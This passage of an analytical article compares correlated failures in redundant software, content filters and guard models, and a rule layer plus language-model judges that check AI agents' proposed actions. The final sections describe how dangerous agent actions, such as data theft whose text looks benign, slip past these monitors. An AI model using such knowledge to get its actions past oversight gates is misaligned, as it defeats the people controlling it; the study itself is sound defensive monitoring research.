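So the two methods can fail independently even if they share some weaknesses, as long as their hard inputs overlap no more than chance would produce. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that even if the overlap is larger, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. The joint failure rate for a mixed pair can't exceed the average of the joint failure rates for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs. But if B is a much worse method than A, two A programs might still fail together less often than an A and a B.

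Bishop reports some evidence that errors can offset each other. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up, researchers switched individual faults on and off in early versions of these programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused a joint failure. Some pairs did so far more often than they would have if the faults were independent, and others far less often.

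In the pairs with strongly negative dependence, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's only a correct 1 into a 0, so the two could never be wrong together. Similarly, if one safety classifier errs only by raising false alarms and another only by missing harm, they will never both miss the same harm.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism of the 1986 experiment came from Avizienis and his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

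Avizienis dismissed the participants as "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson point out that his own experiments also used students, although he had paid them to work over the summer. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that participant's program tended to fail on the same inputs as one by a Virginia student with none. The critics offered no evidence that professionals' errors are more independent than students', but Knight and Leveson couldn't show the opposite from this one case.

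Critics also thought the program was too small to allow much diversity. The specification was 6 pages long and the shortest program 327 lines, while a UCLA experiment on flight control had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. According to the reply, both are tiny by industry standards, where a medium-sized program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines. The UCLA specification was longer partly because it prescribed algorithms, which would make the programs more alike. Knight and Leveson had already acknowledged in 1986, however, that their results apply only to small parts of a large system.

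The third complaint was that the students had followed no prescribed development method and that 200 test inputs were too few. Knight and Leveson answer that the students also tested their own programs and that the 200 inputs were used only to screen programs for entry into the experiment. The students' programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although that experiment's inputs may have been unusually hard.

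The critics also said the flight-control experiment had produced a different result. Its researchers removed 82 faults from six programs before the acceptance test, and only one pair of faults was identical. But this doesn't measure how often programs fail together, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. The flight-control team had not tested for independence. A NASA-led group tested for it with 20 programs, using a development method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to that group.

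The reply is convincing on independence, but the critics were probably right that a better method leaves fewer shared faults. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment with stricter procedures and much heavier testing. At the end, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults, and no fault had affected more than two programs, whereas one fault in Knight and Leveson's experiment affected four. It matters less whether faults are independent if almost none remain.

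### Versions written by language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects programs. The agents worked from Knight and Leveson's original specification. Each of 23 models attempted the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed a test with 200 inputs. Language models wrote the rules, but the finished programs are rule-based classifiers like the students'.

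Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. The average was 387 failures, compared with 702 for the students. However, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

This excess of 3.7 times is misleadingly small beside the tenfold excess of 1986, because pooling the three languages greatly raised the expected number of joint failures but barely raised the actual number. Within each language alone, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. There are only 429 such inputs in total, so at least 399 must be the same for all three languages. For the 13 Pascal programs alone, only 2.7 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

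The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. As a result, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures only from 387 to 131, whereas the students' 1986 results imply a fall from 702 to about 37.

The most common fault was again a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has radius 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. If the given radius is 6, the faulty programs wrongly conclude that the points don't fit.

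Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems wrong for this fault, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one answer. They make a better case for two other conditions, where the specification leaves unclear which of two angles to compare with a threshold. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with the supplied comparison function it can change the result in borderline cases. The reference program follows one reading, so a program that follows the other counts as failing. Knight and Leveson believed that none of their shared faults came from ambiguity, but this case is similar enough to the cosine mistake to make the distinction between ambiguity and programmer error less clear.

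Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They asked 12 models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and compared programs that had passed three basic tests. If two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests independently, they should share 1.6 failures on average. On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this calculation predicts, and the figure was 72% on tests of extreme or unusual inputs.

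The calculation treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so the excess could come from a few hard tests or from weaknesses the models share. These explanations are equivalent in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where an input is hard if many programs fail on it, whatever the reason.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared ways of making the programs more diverse, scoring each pair on a scale where 0 means independence and higher scores mean more shared failures. Using different models lowered the average score by 0.36, while using different prompts lowered it by only 0.03, even though one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The choice of programming language had a moderate effect. Programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash shared the fewest failures but still scored 0.80, while those by Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 2.40. Many of the models were small or already old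 in 2026. The stronger ones shared fewer failures with other models, so newer models might do better.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the partly correct programs to find out why they failed. One problem was to work out which values on a grid were connected. The 34 programs that failed on it did so in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of where the values were.

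## Content filters and moderation models applied to the same text

Knight and Leveson could judge a program wrong because their specification fixed the correct output for every input. Nobody has written such a specification for harmful text. Each company that builds a content filter chooses its own policy, so an advert for cannabis sweets may break one company's rules but not another's.

Two filters can disagree about the same advert because their makers chose different policies, because the filters apply different interpretations of the same policy, or because one of them fails to follow its policy. If the policies conflict, somebody has to choose between them. If the interpretations differ, clearer wording may settle the difference. A filter that fails to follow its policy needs repair or replacement.

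### Seven systems on the same sentences

AI companies use pretraining filters to remove unwanted text before a language model learns from it. Once the model is in use, they can monitor it with guard models, which are language models trained or instructed to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters and three guard models on the same set of sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

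| System | Type | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | word list | racist and misogynist slurs |
| Shutterstock | word list | sexual vocabulary |
| Dolma | learned classifier | toxic language in general |
| HateBERT | learned classifier | abusive language |
| Llama-Guard 3 | guard model | 14 categories from Meta's usage policy |
| MD-Judge | guard model | 66 categories in 6 domains |
| Qwen3Guard | guard model | 9 categories, with "controversial" as a third verdict |

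Only the two word lists are rule-based classifiers. They flag any sentence that contains a listed word, whatever the context. The other five systems learned from examples what to flag, although guard models also receive a list of harm categories with the text. The researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe.

| Pair | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
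| Shutterstock and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| Shutterstock and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Llama-Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama-Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| Shutterstock and Llama-Guard | 0.25 |

A list of sexual words agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard more closely than Llama-Guard did. Hatebase, Dolma and HateBERT agreed only weakly with all three guard models.

The guard models may be reacting to the same words as the list. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services similarly relied too heavily on words for social groups and struggled with hate speech that paraphrased them. But sexual content also tends to contain sexual words, so a guard model that classified every sentence by its meaning would still agree with the list to some extent. Kappa can't separate these explanations. A better test would use harmless sentences that contain listed words and sexual sentences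 that don't.

Llama-Guard's kappas are low partly because it flags relatively few sentences. Among sentences that mention cisgender people and that at least one filter had flagged, Llama-Guard flagged 21.5% and Qwen3Guard flagged 43.6%. At those rates, their kappa could not exceed 0.52 even if Qwen3Guard flagged everything that Llama-Guard did. In another study, which tested responses from chatbots that look up documents, Llama-Guard was in the pair that agreed most. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.66 between Llama-Guard and another guard model, WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other pairs of automated judges.

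Three filters agreed almost completely on sentences that mention Central America. Of those flagged by at least one filter, Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3%, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while Dolma flagged 8.1%. Stranisci and colleagues interpret the high rates as bias against people from the region. The rates could also be high because most of these sentences came from sexual adverts that mention the region, and the rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

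### Different lists of harms

All four filters left 257,210 of the sentences unflagged. Each guard model classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of these (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. The next table shows the categories each model assigned most often, as a share of its unsafe verdicts.

| Guard model | Most common categories |
|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | intellectual property 34.7%, privacy 33.9%, indiscriminate weapons 6.7% |
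| MD-Judge | representation and toxicity 75.1%, socioeconomic harms 11.8%, information and safety 9.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | non-violent illegal acts 24.0%, politically sensitive topics 22.8%, sexual content 19.7% |

More than two thirds of Llama-Guard's verdicts concern intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was built to detect. Because the filters and Llama-Guard apply different policies, making the filters more accurate at their own task would not remove the disagreement. An unflagged copyright violation is not an error in a list of sexual words, although Stranisci and colleagues describe the filters as missing these harms.

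The policy explanation is weaker for MD-Judge, which placed 2,948 of the sentences under representation and toxicity, a domain that Hatebase, Dolma and HateBERT also cover. The filters may have missed real abuse, MD-Judge may have raised false alarms, or its definition of toxicity may be broader. Nobody has checked all 2,948 sentences, so the audit doesn't show how many each explanation accounts for.

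Guard models can also give the same harm different names. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets that categorized harms differently. One dataset, for example, grouped violence with physical harm, while another grouped it with aiding and abetting. The paper merged overlapping categories into 15 and relabeled the whole collection, because translating the old labels directly introduced errors. Two classifiers can therefore agree that a text is unsafe but disagree about the category, or use the same category name for different texts.

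Moderation models can score very differently on the same dataset when one model's taxonomy includes a harm that another's leaves out. On its developers' own Chinese dataset of politically sensitive prompts, Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 out of 100 in its stricter mode, compared with 19.8 for Llama-Guard 3 and 17.8 for WildGuard. Qwen3Guard's policy includes false information about government actions, historical events and public figures. The other models probably scored low because their makers did not train them to enforce that policy, so the results are weak evidence of how well those models enforce their own policies.

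*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 moderation systems on examples based on more than 150 written policies from eight fields. Llama-Guard 4 caught 76% of violations of cybersecurity rules but only 3% of violations based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Llama-Guard 2, an earlier version, caught 60% of the GDPR violations, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 88%. A company that compared these models only on cybersecurity would learn little about how they differ on data protection.

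Some gaps of this kind have causes other than policy. In the same benchmark, the first version of MD-Judge caught 0.7% of violations in online communities, and the second caught 81%. The first version also caught almost nothing in most other fields. A difference in taxonomy would more likely leave gaps in only some fields, so the cause may be something else, such as an input format that the model was not trained on.

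### Moving the boundary

Even filters with the same list of harms need to decide how serious a case must be. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags raised + all items the benchmark labels unsafe)

F1 has the same formula as positive agreement, with the benchmark's labels in place of a second classifier, so it measures agreement with whoever labelled the benchmark.

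Suppose a benchmark contains 300 clearly unsafe prompts, 200 borderline ones and 500 clearly safe ones, and a classifier sorts them all correctly into these three groups. If the benchmark labels borderline prompts unsafe, the classifier gets an F1 score of 100% when it flags them and 2 × 300 / (300 + 500), or 75%, when it lets them through. If the benchmark labels them safe, the two scores are reversed. The classifier separates the groups perfectly in all four cases, so the scores differ only because of how borderline prompts are treated.

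The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows the same pattern in real benchmarks. Qwen3Guard labels a text "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on context or might be disputed. Users can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 scores on three sets of prompts for the largest version of Qwen3Guard and two other guard models.

| | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
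|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 91.4 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 76.0 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 71.5 | 79.5 | 53.8 |

Qwen3Guard's score changes by 12 to 15 points depending on how the user treats one of its verdicts, and the better treatment depends on the benchmark. WildGuard scores 18 points higher than Llama-Guard 3 on Aegis but 7 points lower on OpenAI Moderation, so which model appears more accurate also depends on the benchmark.

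Strictness alone doesn't explain all the disagreement. Qwen3Guard's loose mode does much better than its strict mode on both OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, which suggests that the people who labelled these datasets were fairly permissive. Llama-Guard 3 does well on OpenAI Moderation but badly on ToxicChat, so it must also differ from the other models in the kinds of content it flags.

The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard on English prompts uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. Strict mode alone averages 86.2 and loose mode alone averages 86.3, both slightly below the best competing model's 87.0. Choosing the mode after seeing the scores is reasonable if the aim is to show that Qwen3Guard can fit different policies. But a company with a new policy would first need its own labelled examples to find out which mode fits.

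The choice of mode matters less for chatbot responses. On the seven English response benchmarks, the largest gap between modes was 6.3 points, compared with 15.4 for prompts. The Qwen Team suggests that some benchmark makers allow doubtful prompts because they trust the chatbot to answer safely, while others want to stop such prompts before they reach it. Benchmark makers who disagree about when to intervene may still agree completely about what counts as a harmful answer.

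The Qwen Team defined "controversial" texts partly by its policy and partly by disagreement between models. It noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a model more permissive on borderline cases. It split its data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and a text became "controversial" if the two models disagreed. The boundary between "controversial" and the other verdicts therefore depends partly on the mix of training examples, which the policy doesn't mention.

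Learned filters can disagree even when they share the same training data and policy. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) trained language models to moderate content several times, changing only the random numbers used at the start, and found that about 30% of texts could get a different verdict. It would be sensible to check how often each learned filter disagrees with a retrained copy of itself before attributing a disagreement between two of them to their policies. A word list doesn't need this check because it always returns the same verdict for the same text.

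### One written policy for several models

If different policies were the only cause, giving every model the same text should remove the disagreement. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this with 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many of them with images:

- 1,000 random posts
- 1,000 that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful
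- 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled those
- 1,000 from verified organisations such as newspapers and universities, which the researchers expected to be safe

Two of the researchers labelled every post according to Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

The main comparison used the general language models Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. In one set-up, they received a written policy with up to 177 rules and chose one of 11 labels, including "no moderation". In the other, they received a short definition of each label and ten earlier Bluesky decisions for it. None of the models was a rule-based classifier, because they interpreted text or precedents.

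Bluesky's own system is partly rule-based. A commercial image classifier called Hive, which learned from examples, gives each image a set of scores. Bluesky's program then applies fixed thresholds to them, such as labeling an image as self-harm if its score for that category is at least 0.96. An image that scores 0.95 gets no self-harm label, even if the harm is obvious to a person. Human moderators handle rudeness, intolerance and threats.

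On the random posts, the best model, Gemini, reached an F1 of 60% with the written policy and 59% with examples, compared with 22% for Bluesky's system. Only about 27 of these posts were unsafe, so a few different labels would change the scores noticeably. The examples made Gemma more than six times slower.

Given the full written policy, Gemma and Qwen3.5 had an AC1 of 0.78 on the posts that Bluesky had labelled. The chance agreement used to calculate AC1 is at most 1/11 when there are 11 possible labels, so the two models must have chosen different labels for 20% to 22% of these posts. AC1 was higher on the other groups of posts, partly because both models called most of those safe.

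Gemma and Gemini had an AC1 of 0.82 when they worked from examples. The figure for instructions describes a different pair of models, so the two figures don't show that examples produce more agreement. Gemma chose the same label under both methods for 82.4% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled. Its labels therefore changed between methods almost as often as they differed from Qwen3.5's when both models had the same written policy.

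Part of that difference comes from how the researchers combined verdicts. To fit the examples into Gemma's memory, they asked it separately about sexual, graphic and hostile content, then took the most serious unsafe label, so one false alarm out of three was enough to flag a post. In 27 cases, Gemma labelled a post safe when given instructions but unsafe when given examples, and the human label was "safe" in 22 of them. The examples may also have passed on Bluesky's mistakes, since the researchers judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe.

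Detailed rules raised agreement between most pairs of models and roughly halved the rate at which models flagged random posts. A statement of Bluesky's general principles helped agreement much less and sometimes lowered it slightly. A company that wants consistent verdicts should therefore probably work on definitions and exceptions before it writes general principles.

### Different readings of the same rules

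Many of the disagreements between Gemma and Qwen3.5 were about neighbouring labels, such as "sexual" and "porn", but others were about whether a post needed a label at all. One user wrote, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie." Gemma labelled this a threat under the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 called it safe under the rule that protects provocative political opinion. The policy contains both rules but doesn't clearly rank them, a problem also described in the first section.

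Another user wrote of the US government, "Kill it with fire!" This time Gemma called the post safe and Qwen3.5 called it a threat. Gemma's two verdicts are consistent if it read the ban as covering violence against people but not angry words about institutions. Qwen3.5's are harder to reconcile, because it allowed a call to punch people and flagged a figure of speech about a government. The models may therefore have disagreed once because they read the rule differently, and once because one of them applied a shared reading unevenly.

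Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models which rules supported their verdicts. When Gemma and Qwen3.5 agreed, they cited rules with similar frequency (a rank correlation of 0.82). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. The researchers take this as a sign that the models judge the policy differently. But the models cited rules after choosing a label, and a model that has just chosen "porn" will naturally cite the definition of porn. Some of the drop would therefore occur even if the cited rules had not affected the decision.

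Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Agreement between them was low (kappa = 0.27). They preferred Gemma's label in 89% of the cases where it chose "sexual" and Qwen3.5 chose "porn", so some disagreements seem to have a better answer. Where Gemma chose "rude" and Qwen3.5 chose "safe", they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. When people who know the policy well also disagree, the text itself probably doesn't determine the right label.

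The researchers in this study also had to reconstruct part of the policy, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules that its human moderators follow. They wrote the detailed rules for automated labels from Hive's documentation, with the help of a language model. For rudeness, intolerance and threats, they had only general descriptions and phrases from a Bluesky report. Human annotators also disagreed most on these labels, so a fuller policy might have settled some of the disputes.

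Other research suggests that systems given the same text can still disagree considerably. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a finding that different systems applying the same list of principles agreed only 73% of the time. In the earlier experiment with Anthropic's principles, He and colleagues found that all five models read the rules broadly on average, but that this tendency varied from rule to rule. An instruction to read every rule narrowly would therefore affect some rules much more than others.

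### A safety model with somebody else's policy

Llama-Guard 4 provides a clearer test because Majumdar and colleagues ran it under two policies, first Meta's harm categories, on which it was trained, and then Bluesky's labels and detailed rules. They compared it with Llama 4 Scout, the general model they say it is based on.

| | Safe posts wrongly flagged | Unsafe posts caught among those Bluesky had labelled | Unsafe posts caught among similar, unlabelled posts |
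|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard, Meta's policy | 15.3% | 53% | 47% |
| Llama-Guard, Bluesky's policy | 4.5% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 2.0% | 96% | 93% |

Replacing Meta's policy removed about four fifths of the gap in false alarms between Llama-Guard and Llama 4, so most of Llama-Guard's extra false alarms came from applying that policy to Bluesky's posts. But the new policy closed only about a fifth of the gap in how many unsafe posts the models caught among those Bluesky had labelled, and even less among the similar ones. The difference in policy can't explain the remaining misses.

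Many of these were rude posts or graphic images that Llama 4 flagged under the same policy. Differences in interpretation might explain the disagreement over some of the rude posts, because the policy allows crude language that doesn't attack anyone. However, Majumdar and colleagues report that Llama-Guard often missed insults aimed at particular people. The rule on graphic images has no similar exception and specifically mentions severe wounds and dead bodies. A model that passes such an image has most likely failed to follow the policy, though it may also have failed to recognise what the image shows.

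Training a safety model to accept new policies doesn't guarantee better results. Shieldstral, a guard model built for this purpose, caught 96% of the unsafe random posts but flagged 34% of all random posts, compared with 10% for the general model it is based on. This may be partly because the researchers asked Shieldstral ten separate questions about each post, one for each harmful label, and flagged the post if any answer was yes. If each question had an independent 4% chance of a false alarm, ten questions would wrongly flag 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%, of safe posts.

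Researchers can test whether a model follows a policy by rewording the policy without changing its meaning. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model assessed an AI agent that had republished text from a public health website. The model returned "safe" in all three runs with the original policy, and again when the researchers rewrote the policy in the passive voice. With another rewording, it returned "unsafe" and cited a rule about sharing private information. Since the meaning had not changed, neither a new policy nor a real ambiguity in the old one explains the different result.

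*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked four language models to state their safety rules, then tested whether their behavior matched. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency ranged from 0.25 for a Llama model to 0.80 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The models stated the same type of rule, such as an absolute ban, in only 5 of 45 categories of harm. Models can therefore have different policies and also fail to follow them, and comparing only their verdicts would not separate these two sources of disagreement.

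### Benchmark labels as truth

Hand labels don't necessarily show which filter is right. In the audit of web sentences, two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guard models flagged. These figures are not false-alarm rates, since the researchers chose many of the 500 sentences because the systems disagreed about them. They also asked the students to decide whether to remove a text by weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it, not to judge whether it was unsafe. The kappa for agreement between the two students was 0.46.

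People mislabel text or disagree about it for the same three reasons that classifiers do. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a study of safety labels, describes annotators, in this case language models, that failed to follow instructions by marking a safe response as unsafe because the prompt was unsafe, although their task was to judge the response. Others disagreed because the policy didn't say how to treat a reply that refuses a request and then explains how to search for the answer. Still others disagreed because their values differed, for example about sexual information.

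*Digital Guardians* (2025) tested moderation services on comments from German newspapers and found that the benchmark had broken its own rules by labelling at least one comment as harmless. When annotators reviewed part of the test set, they were unanimous on 155 decisions and divided on 158. The benchmark and the services also defined hate speech differently. Correcting wrong labels would make the scores more reliable, but a service could still lose points for following its own definition.

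Researchers increasingly use language models to produce the labels. Kang and colleagues prompted models to write examples that break a given rule and similar examples that don't. This ties each label to a written rule, but the label can still be wrong if the model misunderstood the rule. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* accepted a label automatically if three models agreed on both the verdict and the category, which settled 20,133 cases, and sent the rest to human experts. As in the early software experiments that relied on agreement between two programs, a mistake shared by all three models is accepted as correct.

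## A rule layer and language-model judges checking the same agent actions

Developers give AI agents tools for running commands, sending requests and changing files. A single mistaken command can delete a company's database, so many developers add a gate, a program that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. Some use several gates, so that a dangerous action has to get past all of them. If one gate misses 13.4% of dangerous actions, another misses 10.5%, and their errors are independent, only 1.4% get past both.

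In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether gates make errors independently. Yang ran one rule-based gate and four LLM judges on the same 1,119 actions, so the study can compare pairs of judges with pairs of a judge and the rule-based gate.

### Five gates and three sets of actions

The rule-based gate is the default rule set of AgentTrust, an open-source program that checks agents' actions. It has 174 rules, each matching a pattern in the action's text. The four judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang prompted them to rate each action on five dimensions of risk and then give a verdict.

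Every gate can return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". *AgentTrust* (May 2026), Yang's first report on the program, defines these verdicts so that the action goes ahead after "allow" or "warn", while "review" passes the decision to a human or a second policy.

Of the 1,119 actions, 560 carry the label "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". Yang counted misses on the 560 that a gate should block. They come from three sets:

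| | Actions to block | Missed by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning set, which the developers used to adjust the rules | 129 | 6.2% |
| Follow-up set, written later by the same project team | 344 | 6.1% |
| Held-out set, mostly about cloud services, databases and software supply chains | 87 | 52.9% |

The rules also had an advantage on the follow-up set, because when an action in that set showed that a rule was missing, the team added the rule and kept the action in the set.

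### The pair that disagrees more

If "review" counts as a catch, the rules missed 75 of the 560 actions (13.4%), and Opus and Haiku each missed 59 (10.5%). Yang also reports how many actions each pair missed together, and the other counts below are calculated from these figures.

| | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 433 | 471 |
| Exactly one misses | 68 + 52 = 120 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
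| Both miss | 7 | 29 |
| Joint misses expected if errors were independent | 7.9 | 6.2 |

The rules and Opus disagree on twice as many actions as the two language-model judges, Haiku and Opus. Yet the rules and Opus both miss only 7 actions, about a quarter as many as Haiku and Opus both miss. Those 7 are close to the number expected if the rules and Opus missed actions independently. Haiku and Opus share nearly five times as many misses as independent judges would.

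Replacing the rules with Haiku would raise agreement with Opus from 79% to 89% of these actions, but it would also raise the number of dangerous actions that get through from 7 to 29. A developer who looked only at agreement could easily conclude, wrongly, that the rules are the unreliable gate.

The disagreement identity gives two sources for the 60 extra disagreements. Sixteen arise because the rules miss 16 more actions than Haiku. The other 44 arise because the rules share 22 fewer misses with Opus than Haiku does, and each of those adds two disagreements. Only the 44 reflect better protection. A gate that allowed everything would disagree with Opus on 501 of the 560 actions but stop none of the actions that Opus misses.

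These figures also depend on running both gates on every action. In the version of AgentTrust that Yang described in May, the optional judge ran only when the rules returned "review" or, in some cases, "warn". A judge used this way can't catch anything the rules allow, however independent its errors are.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Joint misses alone don't show how independent two gates are, because two accurate gates will share few misses even if their errors are strongly dependent. Yang therefore converts the joint miss rate into the number of independent gates, or layers, that would produce it. If each layer misses a share g of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, n layers together miss gⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

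n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product.

- For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125. So n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06.
- For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052. So n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 1.32.

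By this measure, adding the rules to Opus helps as much as adding an independent layer, while adding Haiku helps about a third as much.

The lowest possible value of n is not always 1. Two gates can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, so n can't fall below a floor:

floor = ln(lowest individual miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1.06 for the rules and Opus, and exactly 1 for Haiku and Opus because they have the same miss rate. It can be much higher when the miss rates are far apart. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the 560 actions. Pairs of this list and a judge score between 1.91 and 1.97, close to the score for independent checks, but their floors are already 1.83 to 1.88. They would therefore score nearly as high if the list caught nothing that the judge missed.

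The next table gives the results under Yang's strict definition, which counts "review" as a miss.

| Gates | Joint misses | n | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 35 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.32 | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 and one Claude judge | 27 to 32 | 1.34 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

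Under this definition, the rules with any single judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together.

The result held even when individual miss rates changed a lot. When "review" counts as caught, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 when Yang repeated the test with older versions. In that repeat, two judges still scored only 1.20 to 1.37 under the strict definition, while the rules with one judge scored 1.88 to 2.18.

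Yang could run that check only by recording which model version answered each request. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had sent to Opus 5, and this record was usually the only sign of the switch. A company that tests its gates without keeping such a record may not know which model it tested.

### "No dependence found" and "independent"

The rules' errors were almost uncorrelated with the judges' errors. Under the strict definition, phi was between −0.03 and 0.05 for the four rule-judge pairs and between 0.33 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges.

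Yang tried to go further and show that the rules and judges are independent. The test used the odds ratio, which divides the odds that the rules miss an action when the judge also misses it by the odds that they miss it when the judge catches it. A ratio of 1 means independence. Yang decided in advance to accept a pair as independent if the 90% confidence interval for its ratio lay entirely between 0.5 and 2.

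None of the four pairs passed. With "review" counted as caught, the interval was 0.37 to 1.79 for the rules and Opus, and 0.31 to 10.02 for the rules and GPT-5.5. For three pairs, the interval would have been too wide to pass even if the estimated ratio had been exactly 1, because there were too few joint misses to measure the ratio precisely.

Yang had also planned a looser test that accepted any pair with phi credibly below 0.30. All four rule pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio was 8.5. Yang discarded the test because the plan ruled it out if it accepted a pair of judges known to share errors. The study found no dependence between rules and judges, but that is not enough to justify calculating a new system's joint miss rate by multiplying the separate miss rates.

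### Accuracy alone and added coverage

Developers usually report how accurate a gate is on its own, but someone who already has three gates needs to know how many actions a fourth would catch that all three miss.

The three Claude judges together miss 32 of the 560 actions under the strict definition, or 26 if "review" counts as caught. The table shows what each possible fourth gate adds.

| Added gate | Missed alone (strict) | Caught of the 32 (strict) | Caught of the 26 ("review" as caught) |
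|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 13 | 21 |
| AgentTrust's rules | 13.9% | 28 | 22 |
| The same rules plus a cloud rule pack | 11.1% | 28 | 22 |
| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 has the lowest miss rate of the four, but under the strict definition it catches fewer than half as many of the remaining actions as the rules do.

The cloud rule pack cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, so a developer who tested the rules alone would have had good reason to install it. But it caught nothing that the three Claude judges, or any other group of three judges, had missed. On the held-out set, all four judges had already caught every action that the pack newly caught.

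An earlier report, Yang's *AgentTrust* (June 2026), suggests why. It distinguishes threats that have a recognisable signature in the text from threats that depend on intent. A command that reads a customer table may look the same whether the agent is preparing a report or stealing the data. Adding the cloud rules raised accuracy on the held-out set from 48% to 56%, but accuracy did not change for databases or software supply chains, where many threats depend on intent. The cloud rules helped with actions that look dangerous, which language models already recognise.

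Yang argues that no number of rules could separate two actions with the same text. That is true of rules that read only the text, but other rules could check facts outside it, such as the user's permissions. Yang didn't test rules like these.

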